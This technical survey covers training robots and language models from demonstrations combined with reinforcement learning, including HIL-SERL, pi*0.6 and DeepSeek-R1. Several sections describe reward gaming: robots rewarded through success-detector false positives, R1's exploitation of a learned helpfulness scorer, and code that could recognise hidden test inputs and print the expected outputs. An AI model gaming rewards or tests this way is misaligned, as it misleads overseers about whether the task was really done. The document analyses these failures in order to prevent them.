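| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, but only the χ² penalty clearly improved on the reference policy in all three environments. With that penalty, the learner achieved about 85% of the possible gain in traffic and glucose control but only 11% in the pandemic simulation.

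These figures are optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. An engineer who cannot measure the true reward cannot choose the strength that way, and the theoretical value depends on r, which is also unknown. The reference policies were also not clones of a few recordings; the traffic one, for example, was a standard model of human driving.

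The guarantee also requires that the learner never does anything the reference policy never does. If the teacher never took the short path with the cup, a learner that takes it even once makes χ² infinite, whether or not there is a vase. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) has the same difficulty. Its method trains a policy against the worst true reward that would have the required correlation with the written one. That correlation doesn't restrict the true reward where the reference policy never goes, and the paper acknowledges that its constraints "become vacuous" there.

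A reward can also be wrong about behaviour that the recordings cover. The teacher with the cup sometimes takes the short path. This path scores higher than the long one under the written reward but lower under the true reward, which includes the risk to the vase. The two rewards are negatively correlated across her choices, so the guarantee does not apply.

### Aiming for the teacher's reward

A learner can also stop trying to get the highest reward. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, score each demonstration with the reward function and train the learner to match that score. Its new reward is

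−(R(learner) − R(demonstration))²

In the cup example, a demonstration on the long path has a return of 10. Another trip with a return of 10 now scores 0, and the short path, with a return of 14, scores −16. This removes the learner's incentive to find exploits with higher returns than the teacher's, but also its incentive to find a better route.

Rita and colleagues trained a language model using as its reward the average log-probability that a second, fixed language model gives to each word of a text. When they trained the model to maximise this reward, it wrote repetitive text that scored higher than human writing, so a score above the human teacher's was a sign of gaming here. When they trained it to match the score of human-written Wikipedia passages instead, its average score came within 1% of the passages' average and its text was more natural.

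It was not in their test on summaries of Reddit posts, where the reward came from a model of human preferences. The table gives length in tokens, the word fragments a language model writes. Another language model scored success and naturalness from 0 to 1.

| Summaries | Reward | Length | Success | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Trained for the highest reward | 5.64 | 95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
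| Trained to match the demonstrations' reward | 4.17 | 138 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Trained to match their reward and length | 4.23 | 39 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Maximising the reward did no visible harm, and matching the demonstrations instead lowered the reward by almost 1.5 points without measurably improving quality. However, the judge was a language model and may have missed problems that a person would notice.

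A model can match the reward of the demonstrations and still differ from them in ways the reward does not measure. The demonstrations were short, but the reward did not measure length, and the model that matched their reward wrote summaries more than three times as long. It learned to be brief only after Rita and colleagues noticed the difference and added length as a second reward to match. A robot with the cup could likewise match the teacher's 10 points by taking the short path past the vase and then waiting four steps before it reaches the goal.

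## Robots that practise after being shown

A physical robot has no game score, so a person or a machine has to judge each attempt. A success detector is a program or trained classifier that supplies the reward by deciding whether the robot did the task. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines such a detector with demonstrations and with corrections from a person who watches the robot practise. The system, HIL-SERL, extends the SERL package. It learned tasks such as plugging in computer parts, fitting a car dashboard and flipping an object in a pan.

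### One task from start to finish

In one task, the robot starts with a memory card in its gripper and must push it into its slot on a computer's motherboard. Too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it partly out of the slot.

Luo and colleagues train the success detector first. To collect the training images, a person steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a hand-held 3D controller, and clicks a button when the card is fully in. About five minutes of this typically gives 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. The researchers take an image network that already recognises everyday objects, add two small layers and train it to tell successes from failures. For the memory card, the detector uses images from two cameras on the robot's wrist and classifies 97% of test images correctly. During practice, the robot receives a positive reward when the detector recognises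 success and 0 otherwise.

The person then records 20 successful demonstrations. Many robot systems would clone these, but HIL-SERL just puts them in a replay buffer and learns with RLPD, which trains on equal amounts of data from the demonstrations and the robot's own practice.

The robot starts each attempt from a slightly different position, within 4 centimetres and 6 degrees. It chooses ten actions a second and has ten seconds to finish. When it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, the person briefly takes over with the SpaceMouse. The system stores these corrections with both the demonstrations and the practice data, but stores the robot's own steps only with the practice data.

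As in DAgger, the corrections cover states that the learner reaches. But HIL-SERL also uses the reward when it trains on them, so it can move away from a slow correction. Luo and colleagues warn against frequent long interventions that finish the task, because these lead the critic to overestimate values. The critic probably credits the robot's earlier states with a success that only the person could have achieved from there.

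Training took an hour and a half and 32,000 steps, or about 53 minutes of movement. By the end, the robot no longer needed help, and it inserted the card in all 100 test trials. A policy trained only by imitation, with the same number of demonstrations and a similar number of corrections, succeeded in 29.

The robot was also faster, at 4.8 seconds compared with 8.3 for the imitator, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the discounted reward.

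The table shows results for this and four other tasks, with 100 test trials each.

| Task | Practice | Imitation with corrections | HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
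| Hand an object from arm to arm | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Thread a timing belt onto pulleys | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

### What the corrections contribute

Luo and colleagues also trained the robot on three tasks without human corrections. When it had no demonstrations either, it never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations, it succeeded in 48% of attempts at the memory card task, none at the dashboard task and all at flipping an object in a pan. Corrections therefore mattered most where the robot has to react to contact between parts. The flip is largely one planned movement, which the robot could perfect without corrections.

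Luo and colleagues also tested DAPG, the method with an explicit imitation term, using 200 demonstrations. It succeeded in 8% of attempts with the memory card, 18% with the dashboard and 72% with the pan. They blame the pull towards the demonstrations, since cloning did badly on these tasks too. However, DAPG had no corrections, so the fairer comparison is with HIL-SERL without corrections. DAPG did worse than that version on the memory card and the pan but better on the dashboard, where even weak imitation helped.

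Corrections also make success rates during training hard to interpret, because some attempts may have succeeded only because a person intervened. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which uses HIL-SERL as a baseline, also begins with 20 demonstrations and adds SpaceMouse corrections. It tests the final policies separately, with nobody intervening.

### A person at the keyboard

On seven of the eight tasks in *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), a human supervisor presses a key when the robot succeeds, which gives it a reward of 1. Small penalties for each step and for jerky movement encourage the robot to work quickly and smoothly. The remaining task, pushing a T-shaped block into a target position, uses a hand-written dense reward that penalises the block's distance from the target, jerky pushes and any step in which the block hardly moves.

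RL-100 first trains a policy to imitate demonstrations. The robot then collects attempts with its current policy, trains on all the data stored so far and repeats the cycle. A final, shorter stage updates the policy on fresh attempts. The average success rate over the eight tasks was 68% after imitation, 92% after the repeated training on stored data and 100% after the final stage.

People recorded 804 demonstrations in 12.5 hours, and the robots made about 7,000 practice attempts in another 85 hours. On the block-pushing task, the trained robot finished 20 attempts in the time the expert demonstrator needed for 17.

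### A model that predicts progress

A single reward at the end of a long task doesn't show which movements helped, so Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, train a second network to predict progress. Their main model, from the company Physical Intelligence, is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements (a vision-language-action model). It first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots.

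A person labels each attempt at a new task as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step before the last, 0 for a successful final step and a large negative number for a failed one. The return from any step in a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps remaining.

The progress model, a value function, learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. It divides the range of possible returns into 201 bins and estimates a probability for each. It is trained to match the outcomes of recorded attempts, so it predicts how long the people and policies in the data would take to finish from the current state, rather than how long the best possible policy would take.

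The predictions then show which movements helped. Suppose the model expects 100 more steps, and ten steps later it expects 80. The advantage of those ten steps is

−10 + (−80) − (−100) = 10

The robot has saved ten steps compared with the prediction. If the model instead predicts 120 more steps after a fumble, the advantage is −10 − 120 + 100 = −30.

Amin and colleagues label a recorded movement positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded movements, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works on its own, the policy always receives the positive label.

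Suppose the recordings place a mug slowly 80% of the time and quickly 20% of the time, and that 30% of the slow placements and 90% of the fast ones have a positive label. Slow placements with a positive label then make up 24% of all placements, and fast ones make up 18%. Fast placements are therefore 43% of the positive examples, so the robot now places the mug quickly 43% of the time instead of 20%. Like a KL penalty, this shifts the policy towards better movements without taking it far from the data.

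Corrections are an exception because Amin and colleagues always label them positive, which gives the teacher priority over the reward. This assumes that people always correct the robot well, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even expert operators are inconsistent. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and rely on the robot's own practice to improve details such as speed.

The robots made espresso, assembled cardboard boxes and folded laundry. Practice more than doubled successful attempts per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were near or above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot improved at folding T-shirts and shorts from its own attempts alone, making 300 in each of two rounds. Box assembly took 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. The number of boxes assembled per hour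 fell after the first round before it doubled.

### Practice in simulation, demonstrations from reality

A simulator can supply the reward automatically and avoid wear on the robot, but its images and physics differ from the real ones. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, therefore combine simulated practice with real demonstrations. They first clone a mixture of simulated and real recordings. The model then practises in simulation while minimising

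L_RL + β · L_imitation(real demonstrations)

The first term trains the model to earn more reward in the simulator, and the second keeps it imitating 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task. Most of the imitation terms described so far help a learner find a reward or protect its early skill. This one also preserves the model's ability to interpret real camera images.

The table gives average success rates on four real tabletop tasks for two vision-language-action models.

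| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning real demonstrations | 9% | 27% |
| Cloning real and simulated demonstrations | 40% | 46% |
| The same, then simulated practice with real imitation | 64% | 66% |

The averages combine tasks with very different success rates. After the full training, π0.5 closed a drawer in every trial but pushed the correct cube in only 18%. Shi and colleagues tested one trained copy of each model, so the figures do not show how much results vary between training runs.

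*OneDemo* (Qian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) needs only one demonstration. The program divides the recorded movement into parts and uses a sparse success reward to learn how long each part should last and how to shift it for new object positions. It averaged 93% success on 15 tasks, but all were in simulation, where a program can check success exactly.

The physical systems differ mainly in who or what makes that check:

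| Work | Demonstrations for a new task | Who or what judges success | Other terms in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 20 to 30 | Trained classifier, or a person for one task | Small penalty for using the gripper on some tasks |
| Lei and colleagues | About 100 on average | A person, except for block pushing | Time and jerky movement |
| Amin and colleagues | Added to a large pretrained model | A person | Time |
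| Shi and colleagues | 20 to 50 real, 1,000 simulated | The simulator | Imitation of real demonstrations, as a separate loss |

### How success detectors fail

A false positive is a failed attempt that the detector accepts as a success. It is more harmful than an ordinary classification error because the robot is rewarded for the behaviour that caused it and learns to repeat that behaviour. Suppose a memory card resting crookedly on its slot looks fully inserted in the wrist camera's view. If the robot can rest the card there faster than it can insert it, the discount makes the false success more valuable than a real one. A false negative mostly slows learning, because the robot does the task but receives no reward.

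Luo and colleagues report accuracies of 95% to 99% for their detectors, depending on the task, but do not report false positives and false negatives separately. For example, on a test set with 200 successes and 1,000 failures, a detector with 95% accuracy makes 60 mistakes. It would reward 6% of the failures if all 60 were false positives, or miss 30% of the successes if all were false negatives. A useless detector that labelled every attempt a failure would have 83% accuracy on the same test set.

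Small error rates also add up over an attempt. If a detector wrongly accepts one failure image in a hundred and checks 100 failure images, the chance of at least one false reward is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, assuming the errors are independent. Real errors are correlated because neighbouring images look alike, and they tend to come from particular poses. This may make false rewards rarer at first, but the robot can learn to repeat those poses.

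Practice also changes the images the detector receives. Its training images are recorded while a person steers the robot, but a learning robot reaches poses no person would choose. Luo and colleagues therefore recorded extra examples of likely false positives and false negatives for some tasks. Someone watching the practice can also notice when a failed attempt is rewarded and add its images to the training set.

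The cameras limit what a detector can judge. HIL-SERL's detector for the USB cable uses a single side camera, and the one for the memory card uses only the wrist cameras. If the gripper or a cable hides the gap between a plug and its socket, success and failure look the same, and more training on those images won't help the detector tell them apart. A person pressing a key can look from another angle, but may be tired or inattentive.

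If a progress model wrongly rates a crooked box as nearly finished, it gives positive labels to the movements that led there. But in Amin and colleagues' system, a person still judges the final result and the model trains again on the new outcomes, so further failures should lower its estimate for crooked boxes. A success detector's false positive isn't corrected this way, because the detector's output is itself the reward.

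Even a perfect detector can reward the wrong behaviour if the definition of success leaves something out. Amin and colleagues' ordinary laundry test requires a folded shirt in the right corner of the table within 200 seconds. A stricter version also requires the collar to be centred and face up. The robot often failed this version at first, but succeeded in 97% of trials after two rounds of 600 attempts, with no new demonstrations or corrections. Changing the label was enough to change the behaviour, but someone first had to think of including the collar in the definition of success.

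Damage and roughness are harder to label from the final state. HIL-SERL partly handles them outside the reward, by limiting the force the arm can apply. For most tasks, the arm's controller behaves like a spring that pulls the gripper towards a target position. The spring's force is its stiffness times the distance to the target, so limiting the distance limits the force. For example, with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 1 centimetre, the spring can pull with at most 10 newtons. Below the force limit, a rough insertion and a gentle one earn the same reward if they take the same time.

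The motherboard provided a check that was not part of the reward. The computer started after the robot had inserted the memory card, a storage drive and a USB cable and clipped the cable in place, so the robot had not broken the parts, at least in that demonstration. There is no equivalent test for a chipped mug, and a detector that checks only for an upright mug on the rack would count it as a success.

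### What a 100% success rate leaves out

A robot can get a perfect score in a limited test and still fail sometimes. A robot with a true success rate of 97% would succeed 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. HIL-SERL assembled a whole IKEA shelf in 10 out of 10 trials, with up to two attempts allowed for each stage. Ten successes are compatible with a true rate as low as about 75%.

RL-100's 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials combine two versions of the policy. The slower version succeeded in all 450 of its trials over eight tasks, and the faster one in all 550 of its trials over seven. Folding a towel with the faster version accounts for 250 of the total, and most of the other results come from 50 trials each. Lei and colleagues didn't run the faster version on the eighth task, removing an orange from a juicer, because they considered that unsafe. The demonstrations already contained sudden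 jumps in the arm's position, and the faster policy made them worse.

The success rates also depend on the test conditions. When Lei and colleagues changed the surface, the objects or their shapes, success without further training ranged from 80% to 100%. Pouring into a new container succeeded only 60% of the time, even after one to three hours of extra training. However, the juicing robot served customers in a shopping mall for about seven hours without a failure.

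HIL-SERL's tests varied the starting positions by a few centimetres at most, and in some tasks not at all. Luo and colleagues did not test it in unstructured surroundings and are unsure whether it would work for much longer tasks. Lei and colleagues add that its tests restricted how the wrist could turn. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises this line of work for not explicitly addressing changes in what the cameras see.

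The physical robots also needed a lot of human attention. People reset the scene between attempts on several HIL-SERL tasks, and someone had to be ready to step in throughout training. Amin and colleagues still rely on people for labels, corrections and resets, which they list as a limitation.

The strongest results are for tasks whose end state a person or camera can check, such as an inserted card, a folded towel or an assembled box. Most of HIL-SERL's tasks take less than ten seconds. π\*0.6 extends these results to tasks with time limits of 200 to 600 seconds, and its raters score several aspects of quality before deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Anything they don't score, such as how hard the robot pressed on the box, is missing from both the reward and the published success rate.

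## Language models trained on examples and then on rewards

When a task has a definite answer, as a maths problem does, a program can check each attempt without cameras or people. Researchers use these checks as a predefined reward, together with demonstrations, to train language models. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and an action is the next token. The policy is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. A written solution is a demonstration because it records the token the teacher chose in each state. The teacher is often a stronger language model rather than a person.

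Supervised fine-tuning on these solutions is behaviour cloning, and it has the same weakness as it does in robots. In training the model continues the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes.

The predefined reward usually comes from an answer checker, a program that gives 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a test suite serves as the checker. This verifiable reward takes little compute but is sparse, since a model may write thousands of tokens before it receives any reward.

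### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained models with and without demonstrations for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first model, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning without demonstrations. It started from a large model that had only learned to predict text from web pages and e-books. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the required markers.

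The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to each question, 16 in this case, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r with the others:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and count only the reward for correctness. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

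R1-Zero could learn because the original model already solved some problems. On AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, its accuracy started at 15.6%. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem has about a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. After 10,400 training steps, accuracy rose to 77.9%. R1-Zero also wrote longer solutions and rechecked its work more often. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent.

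R1-Zero was trained without demonstrations chosen for the task, but its base model had already been trained on many similar texts. DeepSeek acknowledges that this data included a significant amount of reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, started from random moves.

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The reward did nothing to prevent this, because a muddled solution with the right answer scored as high as a clear one.

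### Starting from a small set of examples

For its next model, R1, DeepSeek first collected a few thousand demonstrations, most of which began as R1-Zero's solutions. It kept the readable ones with correct answers, and people rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

DeepSeek describes its motive as mainly "product-driven", because it wanted users to find the reasoning natural to read. These demonstrations therefore served more to teach something the reward left out than to find the reward.

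R1's training had four stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned the original model on the small set and then applied reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. Next it used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tuned the original model on the combined set. Finally, it applied reinforcement learning again, this time also using learned scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives results after each stage. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, Codeforces is a programming contest site, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format.

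| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 1,444 | 46.6% |
| R1 after first fine-tuning | 59.0% | 66.1% | 1,534 | 71.7% |
| R1 after first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 1,687 | 72.0% |
| R1 after second fine-tuning | 78.1% | 71.2% | 1,746 | 78.1% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 2,029 | 83.3% |

Training on a few thousand examples raised AIME accuracy from the original model's 15.6% to 59.0%, still well below R1-Zero. It also made the model much better than R1-Zero at following instructions. Reinforcement learning then closed most of the gap in maths. The final R1 was only two points ahead of R1-Zero on AIME and remained behind it on GPQA Diamond. On a Chinese maths olympiad, R1 scored 78.8% and R1-Zero scored 88.1%.

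The demonstrations clearly changed how the model responded, but there is little evidence that they made it better at maths. The comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the two models also differed in their rewards and in how long they trained.

Reinforcement learning can erode demonstrated behaviour that the reward omits. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a smaller model on the same small set of demonstrations, which it had filtered to remove mixed languages, but the model mixed languages more and more during reinforcement learning. When DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, the model's language stayed consistent. Its maths scores were about the same, and its coding scores fell slightly.

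In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, the KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed changes to the model but did not keep it close to the demonstrations. A KL penalty against the original fine-tuned model might have preserved more of the demonstrated style.

Demonstrations can also teach undesirable habits. R1's reasoning used "I" more often than R1-Zero's because DeepSeek had chosen a first-person style for the examples. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

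### Mixing the teacher's solutions with the model's own

With a weaker model or harder problems, all the answers in a group may be wrong. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by including a teacher's solution in the group. Its method, LUFFY, uses seven answers from the learner and one from R1. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

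If all seven of the learner's answers are wrong, the mean reward is 1/8. The teacher's solution then has an advantage of 0.875, so the learner imitates it strongly. If six of the seven are correct, the teacher's advantage falls to 0.125, the same as that of each correct answer from the learner. If all seven are correct, every advantage is 0 and the imitation stops. The teacher's influence therefore fades separately for each problem, without a preset schedule.

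Apart from a scale factor, LUFFY maximises

Σ f(p) · A + Σ min(ρ · A, clip(ρ) · A)

The first sum runs over the teacher's tokens, and p is the probability the learner assigns to each. The second sum is ordinary GRPO on the learner's own tokens, in which ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the learner generated it. Clipping limits how much one batch of answers can change the model.

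The simplest choice is f(p) = p, but it makes the learner neglect teacher tokens that it considers unlikely, which may be the ones it most needs to learn. In Yan and colleagues' tests, this version improved quickly and then levelled off at about the same performance as ordinary reinforcement learning. They instead used

f(p) = p / (p + 0.1)

which gives more weight to unlikely tokens. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six maths benchmarks. Reinforcement learning without a teacher averaged 45.5%, and fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning 48.2%. On a difficult set of problems, a general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 8B, stopped earning any reward when it practised without a teacher, but with LUFFY it kept improving.

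### Combining imitation and reward in one loss

CHORD, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, introduced, adds the imitation loss directly to the reinforcement learning loss:

L = (1 − μ) · L_GRPO + μ · L_imitation

Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning is a special case in which μ is first 1 and then 0. One version, CHORD-μ, lowers μ gradually from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps, much as DAPG reduced its imitation term for robot hands. Constant values of μ did worse, some of them worse than reinforcement learning alone.

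Zhang and colleagues think the teacher's style conflicts with habits the learner already has. Their learner had already been trained to follow instructions and averaged 659 tokens per maths problem, while the teacher, R1, averaged 6,132. When they fine-tuned the learner on R1's solutions, its accuracy fell, then rose above its original level, then dropped slightly as the learner overfitted.

A second version, CHORD-φ, keeps μ at 0.1 but multiplies each token's imitation loss by p(1 − p). The table compares how strongly each method pushes the learner towards a teacher's token, before multiplying by μ or the advantage. For LUFFY, this strength is p times the slope of f, or 0.1p / (p + 0.1)².

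| Learner's probability for the token | Fine-tuning | LUFFY with f(p) = p | LUFFY | CHORD-φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Both methods give little weight to tokens to which the learner already assigns high probability. LUFFY gives more weight to low-probability tokens because they may contain skills the learner lacks, while CHORD-φ gives them less weight because they may disrupt the learner's existing abilities.

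Zhang and colleagues trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 20,000 other problems:

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 52.1% | 13.2% | 8.5% | 1,423 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 58.4% | 17.1% | 16.3% | 4,830 |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 6,081 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5% | 18.2% | 17.2% | 2,444 |

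The improvements over fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning are small, at one to four points. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the fine-tuned model for this baseline by its test results, which should favour the baseline. CHORD-φ scored about as well as CHORD-μ with solutions less than half as long, so the teacher's solutions were apparently much longer than necessary.

### Rewarding each step for resembling the teacher's

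Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Google and UCLA, give the learner a reward long before it reaches an answer. They split each teacher's solution into steps. The learner receives the problem and the teacher's first few steps, reasons in its own words and then writes the next step. Its reward depends on how closely that step matches the teacher's:

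R = 2M / T

T is the combined length of the two steps, and M is the total length of the passages they share. The reward is 1 for identical steps, 0 for completely different ones, and −1 for a step in the wrong format. It doesn't depend on the reasoning before the step, so the learner can reason differently from the teacher as long as it writes a similar step.

Most attempts begin partway through a demonstration, as with restarts in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Deng and colleagues also compared their method with R³, which starts attempts near the end of a solution and then moves the starting point progressively earlier.

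Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 difficult problems with solutions by R1. Fine-tuning on these solutions made the model worse, and reinforcement learning with an answer checker helped only a little. The step-by-step reward did substantially better than either. The best results came from using it first and then switching to the answer checker. They also report gains on software engineering tasks.

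The second stage is important because resemblance is a poor measure of correctness. Suppose the teacher writes "x = 4" and the learner writes "x = 5". The two share four of their five characters, counting spaces, so the wrong step earns 2 × 4 / 10 = 0.8. If the learner writes "2x = 8", which means the same as the teacher's step, it earns only 2 × 4 / 11, or about 0.73. Real steps are much longer, and a single wrong digit in a long step lowers the reward even less.

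### Sequential and mixed training compared

By 2026, several research teams had reported that mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning worked better than fine-tuning on them first. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found, in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, that two software bugs had weakened the fine-tuning in several of these comparisons, including Yan and colleagues'.

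The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. To save memory, training programs split each batch of examples into smaller parts and add up the resulting updates. In one memory-saving mode, DeepSpeed used only the update from the first part. With eight parts, a model would learn from an eighth of the examples.

The other bug gave every part of a batch the same weight regardless of its length. If one part has 100 tokens and another has 900, each token in the shorter part counts nine times as much as each token in the longer one, when all should count equally. Fixing both bugs raised a fine-tuned model's average score on six benchmarks from 48.3% to 54.0%.

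Limozin and colleagues then compared correct fine-tuning, with and without reinforcement learning, with five mixed methods. The table gives average scores on maths benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY, as rerun by Limozin and colleagues | 46.3% | 14.4% |
| Best mixed method | 53.2% | 21.5% |
| Corrected fine-tuning | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| Corrected fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 57.0% | 43.7% |

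Even with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500, the sequential method averaged 55.6% on the Qwen model and needed less computation than LUFFY. It lost on only one average, which covered three benchmarks outside mathematics. There it scored 59.9%, while SRFT, a mixed method, scored 62.5%.

The gap on Llama may be large because the model started with little mathematical ability and had to learn the basics under LUFFY while most of its own attempts earned no reward. It never got more than 30% of the available reward during LUFFY training, whereas after fine-tuning the same model began reinforcement learning at about 60%.

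In Nair and colleagues' robot experiments, reinforcement learning with an untrained critic quickly ruined a cloned policy. GRPO has no critic, which may be one reason why imitation followed by reinforcement learning works well for language models.

These results overturn the published comparisons for several mixed methods but don't settle the question for all of them. Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY only once per model, took many of the other scores from the original papers and trained only on maths. They did not test CHORD or the step-by-step reward. They also point out mixed training might still help if it starts from a properly fine-tuned model.

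A model's score after fine-tuning can be a poor guide to its score after reinforcement learning. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compared ways of fine-tuning on data with and without written-out reasoning. Mixing the two kinds of data gave the lowest accuracy before reinforcement learning but the highest afterwards on all three benchmarks shown. When the reasoning data came last, the model partly forgot what it had learned from the other data.

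The content of the demonstrations may also matter. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes results on artificial reasoning tasks, where reinforcement learning generalised to unfamiliar problems if fine-tuning had taught individual skills, but generalised poorly if it had taught complete solutions.

### What filtering by a checker guarantees

Most of these projects discard demonstrations with wrong answers. Yan and colleagues began with 94,000 problems and removed solutions that were too long or that the program Math-Verify marked wrong, which left 45,000 problems. DeepSeek generated several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones.

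When the reward is 0 or 1, a solution that earns 1 has the highest possible return. Filtering out solutions that earn 0 therefore makes the teacher optimal under the reward on every problem that remains. Training a model to match the demonstrations' reward, as Rita and colleagues did, would then be the same as maximising the reward and would not prevent gaming.

Unsound reasoning can still lead to a correct final answer. DeepSeek's science questions, for example, are multiple choice, with four to eight options. Suppose a teacher reliably solves half of the questions and guesses among four options on the rest. It gets 62.5% right, and a fifth of the solutions that pass the filter are lucky guesses whose reasoning may be nonsense.

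Such solutions may not lower test scores. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that models can learn from demonstrations with factual errors, so a test that checks only final answers could also miss the bad reasoning.

DeepSeek partly addressed this problem. When fixed rules could not check an answer, it used another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the solution with a reference. The sample instructions covered the reasoning as well as the conclusion, so this check can catch some lucky guesses, although DeepSeek-V3 can also make mistakes. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning data because their correctness is hard to determine.

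The checker can also be wrong. If a reference answer contains an error, the filter removes the teacher's correct solutions and keeps any that make the same error, which reinforcement learning then rewards. An engineer could find such errors by reviewing the rejected solutions before deleting them, since a strong teacher's failure is a good reason to recheck the reference answer.

Test suites need similar checks. For several thousand programming problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generated test inputs. DeepSeek then used known correct programs to remove invalid tests, and known incorrect programs to select tests that exposed mistakes. This is a sensible way to test a reward, but it covers only the kinds of mistakes in those incorrect programs. A model may make new kinds during training, much as a robot reaches poses missing from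 its success detector's images.

### Gaming the scorer during training

*DeepSeek-R1* reports reward gaming with the learned scorer for helpfulness. DeepSeek trained this scorer on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. To reduce position and length bias, it had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times with the answers in random order, and it kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length. During reinforcement learning, the scorer's reward still rose while the model's performance on Codeforces fell.

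DeepSeek limited reward exploitation by using preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It did not use learned scorers as rewards for maths and coding problems, because it had found that models learned to exploit them during long training. For tasks such as writing, which have no reliable checker, it relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

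Answer checkers are harder to game than learned scorers. Yan and colleagues say that rewarding a correct final answer avoids the risk of gaming "to a great extent", but they did not measure how often models exploit such a reward. A model can still earn it by guessing or, on a programming problem, could write code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. DeepSeek's contest problems used hidden tests, which make recognising the inputs much harder, but weak hidden tests can still accept a wrong program.

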